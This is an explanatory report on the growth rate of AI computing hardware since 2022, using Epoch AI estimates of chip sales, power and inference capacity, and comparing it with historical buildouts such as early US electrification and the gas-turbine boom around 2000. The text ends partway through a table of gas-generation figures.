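# How fast past infrastructure was built, and what that implies for the growth of AI computing capacity

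## The question and how growth is measured

AI systems run on specialized chips in data centers, which draw their power from the electric grid. How much work AI can do in a year depends on how many chips exist, how good each one is, and whether there are data centers with power to run them. Better software also gets more work out of the same chip, and an update takes only days or weeks to roll out, while a power plant takes years to build.

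If demand for AI work jumps, how fast could the hardware that does it multiply? Demand for electricity, rail transport, data links and cloud computing has jumped in the past, and we have records of how quickly builders responded. Those records may help us estimate a limit on the growth of AI hardware. They may also mislead, because a chip bought this year does much more than one bought three years ago, whereas railway track changes little.

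AI hardware is used mainly for training and inference. In training, a company produces an AI model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until the outputs are good. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions. The same chips can do both, along with the experiments that precede training. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, OpenAI used about half of its 2025 computing power for inference and half for research and training. It could therefore have roughly doubled its inference by stopping all research and training, but only once. Inference capacity is the amount of AI output that all available hardware could produce in a given time, so moving chips from one use to another doesn't change it.

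The usual unit of output is the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens per second the world's stock of Nvidia Blackwell chips could have written at the end of 2025 if they had all served one open model, Kimi K2.6. The estimate is 20 billion for requests of 8,000 tokens, but one-fortieth of that, 500 million, for requests of 128,000 tokens, the kind that AI agents send when they work through long tasks. Reading a request mostly uses a chip's capacity for arithmetic, writing the reply mostly uses its connection to memory, and longer requests need more of both. Yearly growth in capacity, however, was nearly the same for short requests as for long ones when Epoch AI held the model and the request length fixed. This makes the estimates easier to compare with the historical cases, which are evidence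 about growth.

### Why the speed of building matters

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* argues that labor limits how fast an economy can grow. Chipmakers can double the number of AI chips in a year, but the human population can't grow that fast. If AI could fully substitute for human workers, the workforce could grow as fast as the hardware. The piece estimates that in late 2025 OpenAI had enough hardware to do the work of about 7 million people, counting only tasks that AI could already do. The 90% confidence interval runs from 400,000 to around 300 million, so the estimate gives only a rough sense of scale.

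That number matters a great deal. *Counting AGIs* considers the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. If each copy needs so much hardware that only a few can run, the world will look almost the same the next day. Running a hundred million copies, each as productive as a typical American worker, would be similar to doubling the US workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024.

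Getting from one situation to the other requires building more hardware. If a stock of hardware can run one million AI workers and grows 2.5× a year (each year's stock is 2.5 times the last), it can run a hundred million after about five years, holding chip and software efficiency constant. At 1.3× a year, that takes more than seventeen years. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory placed beside the processor in an AI chip, to calculate that hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could supply the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. They also warn that data center construction could delay bringing this hardware online.

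Growth at a single company is a poor guide to how fast a whole industry grows. OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their computing power faster than the world as a whole, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that they may use a much larger share of the total within a few years. After that, their growth would depend more directly on total production. The quantity to compare across history is the ramp rate, which is how fast an entire industry's capacity grows per year once it starts expanding to meet demand.

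### Choosing the past cases

Reference-class reasoning uses the spread of outcomes in similar past cases (the reference class) as a first estimate, without modelling every chip factory, transformer order and building permit. Past outcomes already reflect the strikes, shortages and lawsuits that plans tend to leave out. The main difficulty is that the estimate depends on which cases the forecaster includes. Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024), in *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*, asked how much carbon dioxide the world could be capturing by 2040. From a low starting point of 0.07 billion tonnes a year in 2030, capture would reach 0.95 billion tonnes a year if it grew like wind power, 1.4 billion if it grew like nuclear power, and 2.2 billion if it grew like solar power. All three are capital-intensive ways of making electricity that expanded with government support, yet the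 highest estimate is more than twice the lowest. A forecaster who can choose among railways, wartime aircraft plants and solar panels has far more room to arrive at the number they wanted. Forecasters can partly remedy this by choosing cases for features that plausibly govern building speed, and by stating those features. Kazlou and colleagues chose theirs for policy support, capital intensity and public opposition, all of which carbon capture shares.

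### Stock, additions and lead time

Installed capacity, or the stock, is everything built so far and still working. Yearly additions are the new capacity that enters service during one year. The growth factor is this year's amount divided by last year's, and it can describe either quantity. Doubling time follows from the growth factor g:

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln g

A growth factor of 2.5× gives a doubling time of about nine months, and a growth factor of 1.07× gives about ten years.

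Some sources report growth in the stock and others report growth in additions, so it helps to know when the two agree. Let A be the latest year's additions. Suppose additions have grown by the same factor g every year and nothing has retired. Then last year's additions were A/g, those of the year before were A/g², and so on back. Adding them all up gives the stock S:

S = A × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …) = A × g/(g − 1)

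The stock is a fixed multiple of the latest year's additions, so when additions grow by a factor of g each year, the stock does too. If g is 2.5, the multiple is 1.67, and 60% of everything ever built entered service within the past year. If g is 1.05, the multiple is 21, and the past year accounts for less than 5%.

Ignoring retirements causes little error for fast-growing industries, because most of their equipment is new. If a share d of the old stock retires each year and the stock still grows by a factor of g, the multiple becomes g/(g − 1 + d). Retiring 10% a year shrinks the multiple from 21 to 7 in the slow industry, but only from 1.67 to 1.56 in the fast one.

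The rule fails when g changes. Suppose additions grow 2.5× a year for a long time and then stay flat. The stock still grows 1.6× in the first flat year and about 1.4× in the second, so a slowdown shows up in additions first. AI hardware is currently close to the steady case. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in additions at about 2.5× a year since 2024 and growth in total computing capacity at 2.6× over a recent year.

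Lead time is the time from the decision to build, or the order, to working capacity. Carbon capture projects take five years on average from announcement to completion, so Kazlou and colleagues could treat capacity in 2030 as the result of plans announced by 2025. Long lead times and fast growth are hard to combine. If additions are to keep growing 2.5× a year and the lead time is two years, customers must now order 6.25 times the capacity entering service this year. With a lead time of five years, they must order almost 100 times this year's additions based on a forecast, which few boards of directors would approve.

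### The S-curve

No industry grows by a constant factor forever. The standard description of growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off as the market fills is the logistic curve, or S-curve. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) traces it to population biology, where the ceiling stood for the population that an environment can sustain. For installed capacity K at time t, the formula is

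K(t) = L / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

where L is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t0 is the time at which capacity reaches half the ceiling. The curve comes from a simple assumption about the speed of growth:

dK/dt = r × K × (1 − K/L)

While K is tiny compared with L, the last bracket is almost 1, and capacity grows exponentially at rate r, multiplying by exp(r) each year. As K rises, the bracket shrinks. The capacity added per year peaks at K = L/2, where it equals r × (L/2) × (1/2), or rL/4.

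An industry that initially grows 2.5× a year has r of about 0.92, so at its peak it adds roughly 23% of its ceiling in a year. In the year centered on the midpoint, its stock grows by the square root of its early growth factor, about 1.6×, even though its annual additions are no longer growing. It takes ln 81/r years, or a little under five, to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling.

The early part of the curve contains almost no information about the ceiling, L. Take two industries that both start with a capacity of 1 and an r of 0.92, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000. After a year they stand at 2.46 and 2.50, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. After five years they stand at about 50 and 89, and after ten at 99 and 905. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) states that forecasters can determine a technology's diffusion timescale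 only once it has passed half of its market, which is too late to be of much use. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (2026) likewise finds that good estimates need data from after the peak in growth. Energy researchers have worked around this by borrowing growth rates from older technologies.

### Growth from a tiny base

Growth rates from a technology's earliest years are a poor basis for comparison. In 1961 the world had 15 working nuclear reactors. Adding five in a single year would have increased that number by a third, but would increase a fleet of 400 by only about 1%. Kazlou and colleagues describe an early phase of niche uses and erratic growth that typically ends when a technology reaches between 0.1% and 2.5% of its final market. Growth rates from before that point mostly reflect a handful of projects.

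Growth rates keep falling after takeoff too, so a fair comparison starts both technologies from the same market penetration, meaning the share of its eventual market that each has reached. Wind power, for example, grew 30% a year on average in the decade after its penetration reached about 0.3%, but 22% a year in the decade after it reached 1.8%. Over ten years, the higher rate multiplies capacity by almost 14 and the lower rate by about 7.

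Any statement about how far along the AI buildout is depends on a guess about the size of the eventual market. For some technologies, that size is easy to guess. *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023), for example, sets the ceiling at the total number of passenger cars. AI has no such obvious ceiling. The 7 million digital workers that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI would equal about 7% of the roughly 100 million knowledge workers in the United States, but the world's working population is some two orders of magnitude larger than 7 million. The ceiling is higher still if cheap AI labor creates tasks that nobody pays a person to do today.

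### Physical and effective capacity

Physical capacity is the amount built, measured in units such as miles of cable, watts, wafers or chips. Effective capacity is the useful output, which also rises when each unit gets better. For example, Broadcom supplies Google's AI chips, called TPUs. According to Epoch AI, its TPU shipments rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while the total computing power of those shipments doubled. Physical growth was about 1.65× and effective growth was 2×, so the average computing power per chip rose about 1.2× (2 ÷ 1.65).

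Most figures for AI hardware are already effective figures. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* calculates it from each chip's peak specification in 8-bit operations per second, so a thousand new chips can count as several thousand H100-equivalents. Real output is lower than peak specifications. When Epoch AI fitted its inference model to real test runs, the chips achieved about 65% of their stated arithmetic speed and 30% of their stated memory bandwidth. Better memory, networking and software can raise output without changing the peak figure. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that gains in inference performance can be much larger than gains in raw speed.

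Historical records are mostly in physical units, and a watt in 1920 was the same as a watt today. Growth in H100-equivalents reflects better chip design as well as the building of factories and data centers, so comparing it with growth in miles of track would count chip designers' work as construction. It is fairer to compare growth in chips, wafers and watts with the physical growth of earlier industries, then estimate the improvement per unit separately and multiply by it.

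## How fast AI computing capacity has grown since 2022

The companies that design AI chips rarely publish how many they sell. Epoch AI estimates those sales from the companies' accounts, and most estimates of AI hardware growth rely on its work.

### Counting chips from company accounts

Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to count them. Epoch AI takes the revenue from AI computing hardware that Nvidia reports each quarter, splits it among chip models, mostly using Nvidia's earnings commentary, and divides each model's share by its estimated price. In the quarter ending January 2025, Nvidia took in about $11 billion from Blackwell, then its newest generation. At roughly $37,000 a chip, that comes to about 300,000 chips. The quarter began in November, so Epoch AI spreads the sales evenly over the three months and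 counts about 200,000 of the chips in 2024.

The weak point is the price, since published figures for a single H100 range from $20,000 to $40,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October. Compared with those figures, Epoch AI's model is slightly high for Hopper, at 4.3 million, and about 15% low for Blackwell, at 2.54 million.

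The evidence for other companies is weaker. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's total spending from Broadcom's statements, and the price per chip from production costs plus Broadcom's margin. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts. It is least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% confidence intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central estimate.

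The final step converts chip counts to H100-equivalents using each chip's peak 8-bit speed. A Google TPU v7 counts as 2.3 H100s, and an Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, counts as about a third of an H100.

Growth rates are more reliable than totals. If Epoch AI's price estimates were 10% too high every year, its chip counts would be too low by the same proportion each year, and the growth factor wouldn't change. Errors that affect one chip generation more than another do change it. For example, Blackwell chips made up most of Nvidia's 2025 revenue, so undercounting them makes growth in 2025 look slower than it was.

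### A surge in 2023, then 2.5× a year

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, as Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026). It grew about 6× in 2023, a surge that Epoch AI links to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which set off a rush to buy Nvidia's new H100.

These figures replace Epoch AI's estimate from early 2026 that capacity had grown 3.3× a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. Epoch AI had fitted a single exponential trend to every quarter, including the surge. One year at 6× followed by two at 2.5× averages about 3.3× a year, so the older figure blends two quite different periods, and projecting it forward would be a mistake.

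A good part of the 2023 surge came from better chips. According to Epoch AI's sales table, Nvidia's quarterly sales of AI chips grew 2.7×, from about 174,000 in the last quarter of 2022 to 466,000 in the last quarter of 2023. The total computing power of the chips sold rose more, by 5.8×, because the H100 had displaced the A100. The surge also started from a small base. Nvidia now sells more than twice as many AI chips in a quarter as it did at the end of 2023.

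Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and Epoch AI points out that sales can dip between chip generations. Nvidia recently started shipping its next generation, Rubin, and had recorded no revenue from it by the end of July 2026.

These figures count chips when companies sell them, which is before they are installed. By the end of 2025 companies had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million were running if chips start work one quarter after their sale, or about 12 million if they take two quarters, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A constant lag lowers working capacity but doesn't change its growth rate, whereas a lengthening lag slows growth. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year while the lag stretches from one quarter to two over a year, working capacity grows only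 about 2× that year. Slow data center construction could therefore hold back AI even while chip sales keep growing quickly.

### Chips, watts and dollars

Epoch AI's January 2026 sales table lists units, rated power, price and computing power for most chips in each quarter. The totals below add up its central estimates for the first nine months of 2024 and of 2025, because its figures for the last quarter of 2025 are incomplete.

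| AI chips sold | January–September 2024 | January–September 2025 | Growth factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of chips | 6.0 million | 7.7 million | 1.3× |
| Rated power of the chips | 2.7 gigawatts | 5.5 gigawatts | 2.0× |
| Price paid for the chips | $73 billion | $135 billion | 1.8× |
| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | 3.4 million | 9.7 million | 2.8× |

The number of chips sold understates how much physical production grew, because newer chips contain more silicon. A Blackwell chip contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, while an H100 contains one. Between the two periods, Nvidia's sales grew only 1.2× in chips but 2.0× in dies, from 2.6 million to 5.3 million. Counting by chips therefore attributes most of the increase in computing capacity to a 2.2× improvement in the average chip and misses most of the growth in die production.

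Power is a better measure here. The total rated power of Nvidia's chips also grew 2.0× over the period, in line with the number of dies. The 2.8× growth in computing capacity therefore splits into 2.0× growth in watts and 1.4× growth in computing per watt. In dollars, it splits into 1.8× growth in spending and 1.5× growth in computing per dollar. Computing per dollar grew unusually fast because Blackwell replaced Hopper during the period. Epoch AI puts the usual improvement at about 1.3× a year.

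The 2.0× figure for watts is approximate. The table has no power rating for 750,000 older Amazon chips sold in the 2024 period, and including them at 300 watts each would reduce growth to 1.9×. Raising the Blackwell count to match Huang's statement would increase growth in watts to about 2.2× and growth in computing power to about 3.1×.

Data on individual sites show similar growth. In Epoch AI's data on more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5× a year, while their power requirements and hardware costs each doubled every year. OpenAI expanded faster than the industry, tripling its data center power in both 2024 and 2025, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Its computing capacity grew about 4× a year, so computing per watt improved by about 1.3× a year.

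The physical ramp rate of the AI buildout is therefore about 2× a year, which is the number to compare with miles of track or megawatts of power plants. The rate was higher in 2023, when the rated power of Nvidia's quarterly sales quadrupled from a very low base, but recent additions are much larger in absolute terms. A data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so the 5.5 gigawatts sold in the first nine months of 2025 needed about 11 gigawatts of electrical capacity.

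### Why capacity for running agents grew 4.6×

Computing power has so far been measured by arithmetic speed. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Jason Li, 2026) introduces the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for a chip's memory and the links that carry data between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with chip sales. By this measure, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI agents) grew 4.6× in the year to mid-2026, while the 8-bit computing power of the same chips grew 2.6×.

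Memory matters so much because a language model uses everything earlier in the conversation to produce each token. The chips store that text in a processed form, called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing it at every step. An agent working on a long task adds to the conversation with every file it reads and every command it runs, so the cache keeps growing. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, notes that long conversations strain high-bandwidth memory, so servers have to move part of the cache to slower storage. Agents also send mostly the same text again at every step, so reusing the cache saves a lot of arithmetic, provided the system can get it to the right chip quickly.

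The 8-bit measure misses differences in memory, which can affect how much a chip produces. Nvidia's H200 is an H100 with more memory, 141 gigabytes instead of 80, but Epoch AI's sales data group the two together and count each as one H100-equivalent. Suppose an AI model takes up 60 gigabytes on either chip. The H100 then has 20 gigabytes left for conversations and the H200 has 81, so the H200 can hold about four times as many at once. Handling more conversations together usually lets a chip produce more tokens per second, though the gain in output is smaller than the gain in conversations because the chip still has to do the arithmetic for each one.

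The same thing happened within the Blackwell generation. The B300 has about 100 gigabytes more memory than the B200, but Epoch AI's table lists the same computing power for both, so each B300 counts as the same number of H100-equivalents as a B200. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold about 541,000 B300s and 347,000 B200s.

The right growth rate depends on the task. The 8-bit figure suits tasks limited by arithmetic speed, as training often is. For the output of AI agents, 4.6× a year is the better estimate, although Epoch AI expects that pace to slow. Both figures describe growth in the total stock of chips, so more than three-quarters of the capacity for agents in mid-2026 came from chips sold within the previous year.

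Construction accounts for very little of the gap between the two figures. If computing per watt was still improving 1.4× a year, the 2.6× growth in computing power means the stock of chips, measured in watts, grew about 1.9×. Agent capacity per watt would then have grown about 2.5×. Only the 1.9× growth in watts is comparable with the growth of railways or power grids.

Even growth of 4.6× may be too slow to meet demand. Epoch AI expects a shortage of computing power if current trends in supply and demand continue, especially for the long requests that agents send. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Since prices rose even as capacity expanded so quickly, buyers probably want more than suppliers can deliver. If so, recent growth is a fair measure of how fast the industry can add capacity.

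### The leading labs and the largest sites

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone used an estimated 10% to 15%, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined used 20% to 30%. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but it assigned around half of that to its cloud business and some of the rest to recommendation systems. Meta owned about a tenth and used much of it to choose posts and advertisements. Smaller AI developers, users of open models, and programs for images, biology and robotics accounted for some of the remaining use.

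These shares are changing quickly. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4× a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's is growing 3× a year. To see how long the leaders can outpace the industry, Epoch AI considers two companies that together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their capacity every year while the world total triples. Their combined share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. If the world total grew 2.5× a year instead, they would reach 80% in about three years.

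The largest single data center has also grown faster than the total. According to Epoch AI, the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3× a year. The record holder in September 2024 was xAI's Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and in late May 2026 it was Meta's Prometheus, with 760,000. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Colossus 2 was the largest by November 2026. These records show how quickly a determined company can concentrate hardware in one place. They are weaker evidence about the industry, because a company can set a record by sending more of its chips to one site, even if world production doesn't increase. The record holder at the end of 2025 had only about 2% of all the AI computing power sold by then.

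### Paying for the buildout

Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers, pay for much of this hardware. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta totaled about $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). By October 2026, the company plans listed in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) added up to as much as $740 billion for the year, or 1.8 times the 2025 figure. These totals include buildings, power equipment and some projects unrelated to AI. Wall Street's consensus forecast for 2026 AI capital spending rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026).

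Until recently these companies could pay for construction out of the cash from their other businesses. Epoch AI compared capital spending with operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment, for five hyperscalers (the same four plus Oracle) from the second quarter of 2023 through the first quarter of 2026. Capital spending grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If those trends continue, spending will overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. That date moves by a quarter or so in either direction depending on where the trend starts and on the seasonal adjustment.

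Oracle's capital spending already exceeded its operating cash flow when Epoch AI published its analysis in June, and Amazon's was close to doing so. Amazon's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) over twelve months had fallen to $1.2 billion, from about $26 billion a year earlier. On the trends at the time, free cash flow would have turned negative at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of that year. But the buildout had pushed both companies into negative free cash flow by late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*.

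All five hyperscalers were profitable when Epoch AI made the comparison, and their profits were rising. They can spend this much and remain profitable because a company pays for a data center up front but subtracts the cost from its profits gradually, over the years it uses the equipment. But they need outside money to keep expanding at this rate, and so far investors have supplied it. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that the five had raised $255 billion by June from selling bonds and new shares, more than twice the total for all of 2025. FactSet (2026) notes that they also use large leasing arrangements. The pace of construction now depends partly on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds in less time than it takes to build a data center.

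Spending growth of 70% a year, combined with chips that deliver 1.3× as much computing per dollar each year, gives about 2.2× annual growth in yearly additions. That is a little below the 2.5× trend, but well within the uncertainty of both numbers. If spending stayed flat, yearly additions would still grow 1.3× a year because of better chips. The total stock, after growing steadily at 2.5× a year, would then grow about 1.8× in the first year of flat spending and 1.6× in the second.

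## Electric power in the United States: first electrification and the gas-turbine boom around 2000

AI data centers need more electrical capacity every year, and the American power industry has expanded rapidly before. The first expansion began in 1882, when electricity was new. Another came around 2000, when gas-turbine makers enlarged their factories to meet a jump in demand that soon faded.

### From Pearl Street to general supply

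Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station in New York opened on September 4, 1882, according to the Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. It was the first plant to make and distribute electricity commercially, and it lit lamps in nearby buildings. The government first took a complete national count of power stations in 1902, so there is no reliable growth rate for the first twenty years, when the industry was tiny.

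From 1902 the government repeated the census every five years. *Electric Light and Power* (Gould 1946) compiles the results for stations that sold electricity to others. The growth factors below are yearly averages since the previous census.

| Year | Generating capacity, gigawatts | Growth factor | Output, billion kilowatt-hours | Growth factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1902 | 1.2 | – | 2.5 | – |
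| 1907 | 2.7 | 1.17× | 5.9 | 1.17× |
| 1912 | 5.2 | 1.14× | 11.6 | 1.15× |
| 1917 | 9.0 | 1.12× | 25.4 | 1.17× |
| 1922 | 14.3 | 1.10× | 40.3 | 1.10× |
| 1927 | 25.8 | 1.13× | 74.7 | 1.13× |
| 1932 | 34.6 | 1.06× | 79.7 | 1.01× |

(The 1902 census measured output over the twelve months to June, so the first output interval is five and a half years.)

Generating capacity grew 21-fold between 1902 and 1927, an average of 1.13× a year, or a doubling every 5.7 years. In Gould's year-by-year estimates, the fastest growth of the 1920s was in 1925, when capacity rose from 17.9 to 21.9 gigawatts, or 1.22×. By comparison, AI hardware, measured in watts, has recently been doubling about once a year.

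Even these rates overstate how fast the country's electricity supply grew. In 1902 many factories and railways ran their own generators, but over the following decades they increasingly bought power instead. The Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy* counts all electricity, whoever generated it. Total use grew 17-fold between 1902 and 1927, while the output of the power stations grew 30-fold, raising their share of the total from about 42% to 73%.

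Bigger and better machines made much of this growth possible. Early stations drove their generators with piston steam engines, which became less efficient above 10,000 kilowatts. Steam turbines, which spin as steam flows past their blades, became more efficient as they got bigger. By the 1940s some had capacities of more than 200,000 kilowatts, over twenty times that of the largest efficient piston engine. Gould credits the fuel savings mainly to better equipment, such as boilers that could withstand higher pressures and temperatures, and only secondarily to size.

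Fuel-burning stations used about 7.3 pounds of coal (or its equivalent in other fuels) per kilowatt-hour in 1902 and about 1.8 pounds in 1927. Total fuel consumption therefore grew less than sevenfold while output grew 30-fold. Water power also helped, supplying between 30% and 45% of output. Without the efficiency gains, the stations would have needed about four times as much coal in 1927 as they burned, and coal might have limited growth.

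Efficiency did much less to raise the amount of electricity produced per kilowatt of capacity. A generator's rating is the power it can deliver, so a company could get more electricity from it only by running it harder or for more hours. Output per kilowatt of capacity rose 1.4× in the 25 years to 1927, while computing per watt of AI chips rose by the same factor in a single year, between 2024 and 2025. AI's lead over early electrification is therefore even wider when measured in useful output rather than watts.

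Companies also learned to send power farther. By 1912, transmission at 100,000 volts was commonplace, although 10,000 or 15,000 had seemed extreme a few years earlier, and a station in a city could supply factories well outside it. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, also point to political changes. Utilities largely escaped regulation by town governments, and investors funded holding companies that ran whole regional networks.

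The book value of the utilities' plant rose from $505 million in 1902 to $12.6 billion in 1937. Gould estimates that the increase was roughly tenfold after adjusting for inflation, though he doubts the accounts are accurate. Capacity grew 30-fold over the same years, so utilities probably needed much less capital per kilowatt by the end.

### Why customers took decades to switch

In 1902 power stations earned more than four-fifths of their revenue from lighting. Many ran only in the evening, and on average the industry generated less than a quarter of what its equipment could have produced running nonstop. Selling power during the day would bring in money without requiring more generators, so companies looked for daytime customers. Some tried daytime service on Tuesdays, the traditional day for ironing, hoping that households would get into the habit of using electricity every day.

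Factories were a much bigger market, and by 1917 industrial power made up 62% of the electricity sold. Industrial customers paid about 1.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, while lighting customers paid 5.5 cents. Counting kilowatt-hours therefore exaggerates growth in the value of the industry's output. Between 1902 and 1917, output grew tenfold in kilowatt-hours, but a little less than sevenfold when Gould weighted each use by its price. Counting AI tokens could similarly exaggerate growth in value if the additional tokens go to uses that customers value less.

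The switch in factories took a generation. Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, list the horsepower of the engines and motors in American factories. From their figures, the electric share was:

| Year | Electric share of factory power |
| --- | --- |
| 1899 | 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 55% |
| 1929 | 82% |

The total horsepower of factory motors grew 25% a year in the 1900s, 13% in the 1910s and 8% in the 1920s. Yet factories added more motor horsepower in the 1920s than in the previous two decades combined, because the slower growth was from a much larger base.

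The delay had a lot to do with how factories were built. In a typical plant, a steam engine or waterwheel turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to the machines. *Historical perspective on the value of electricity in American manufacturing* describes three stages of change. At first, owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the long shaft. Next, they divided the machines into groups and gave each group a shorter shaft and its own motor (group drive). Eventually, they put a motor on each machine and removed the shafts (unit drive).

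Most of the benefit came with unit drive. Owners could arrange machines on a single floor in the order of the work, so materials moved through the plant faster. Buildings could be lighter because their walls no longer had to support heavy overhead shafts. Workers could alter one department without shutting down the rest. Devine (1983) argues in *From Shafts to Wires* that the extra output from the same labor and capital mattered more than the energy saved.

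But an owner usually had to rebuild the factory to get those benefits. Faster, Please!'s *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT* quotes the economic historian Paul David, who argued in 1990 that replacing a plant designed for steam or water power didn't pay while the old one still worked. Many owners therefore waited until they needed a new factory anyway.

David and Wright add that inflation-adjusted electricity rates began to fall substantially only around 1914 to 1917. Good conditions for investment in the 1920s then let companies build new plants around unit drive. Manufacturing productivity (output relative to labor and capital together) grew more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after three decades of growth below 1% a year.

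Electricity was not the only cause of that jump. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and hourly industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, so employers had strong reasons to save labor regardless of electrification. But evidence from individual plants also supports a role for electricity. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) studied North Carolina between 1905 and 1926 and found that plants that electrified increased both their productivity and their output.

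Homes were slower to electrify than factories. Electric lighting reached half of homes only in the 1920s, according to Faster, Please!, and the Census Bureau reports that 78.7% of occupied homes had it in 1940. Almost all city residents had electric light by then, according to the engineering association IEEE (2018), so most homes without it were rural.

Farms got electricity later than towns mainly because they cost more to reach. If a mile of power line passes 50 houses in a town but only three farms in the country, each farm must cover about 17 times as much of the line's cost as each house. Private companies had little reason to build rural lines while they could still find customers in towns. In the 1930s the federal government started funding rural lines and helping farmers get electrical equipment, but farms still bought only 2.6% of the electricity sold in 1937.

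### Did builders or customers set the pace?

If customers were slow to switch to electricity, the industry could perhaps have built faster than 1.13× a year. The First World War partly tests this, because demand exceeded supply in some places. Some industries had trouble getting fuel and bought electricity instead. In 1917 the government allowed power companies in areas of acute shortage to serve priority customers first.

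The stations' output more than doubled between 1912 and 1917, but their capacity grew only 1.12× a year, no faster than before. They met much of the new demand by using existing equipment more, generating 32% of their theoretical maximum in 1917, up from 26% in 1912. The slow growth in capacity is weak evidence of a limit on building, since the shortages came late in the period and workers and materials were also needed for the war. The 1.22× growth in 1925 probably better indicates how fast builders could add capacity in good conditions, although Gould estimated that year's figure from a separate federal series.

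The number of electricians grew more slowly than the stations' capacity, rising about 7% a year from 50,717 in the 1900 census to 212,964 in the 1920 census. Wiring factories and houses took skilled labor, and it would have been very hard to train enough people to double the workforce in a year.

Construction also continued after demand stopped growing. The stations' output fell 13% between 1929 and 1932, as industry cut its electricity use by almost a quarter. Over the same period capacity rose 14%, from 30.3 to 34.6 gigawatts, presumably because companies were finishing stations they had started earlier. In 1932 the stations generated only 26% of their theoretical maximum, about the same share as in 1912.

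This kind of slowdown hurts equipment makers more than power companies, because a power company can earn money from every generator it owns, including old ones, while a generator maker earns most of its money from additions and replacements. Net additions to American capacity fell by 84%, from 2.3 gigawatts a year between 1922 and 1927 to less than 0.4 gigawatts a year between 1932 and 1937, even though total capacity was still rising slightly.

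Nobody could tell where growth would end, either. Gould fitted a curve with steadily slowing growth to the industry's output and calculated that output would peak in 1955, though he warned against using the curve as a forecast. Americans used 2.6 times as much electricity in 1970 as in 1955, so an equipment maker that had planned around the curve would have missed most of the market.

### The gas-turbine boom and bust

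In the early 2000s, demand for electricity in the United States seemed about to surge. GE, Siemens and other makers of gas turbines, which burn natural gas to drive generators, greatly expanded their factories to prepare, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. Demand then collapsed, and the spare factory capacity almost bankrupted them.

That account is short and was written more than twenty years later, but a report from the time is consistent with it. The United States had about 751 gigawatts of generating capacity in the summer of 2000. The Energy Information Administration's *Providing the Power* (2002) reports that by October 2002, officials at the power industry's trade association were calling the outlook for new capacity mixed. Demand was flat, and developers had postponed or shelved a number of projects because they couldn't get funding.

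The use of gas for electricity followed a very different path. These figures come from Electric Power Annual's *Summary Statistics for the United States*:

| Year | Electricity generated from natural gas, billion kilowatt-hours |
| --- | --- |
| 1998 | 531 |
| 2000 | 601 |
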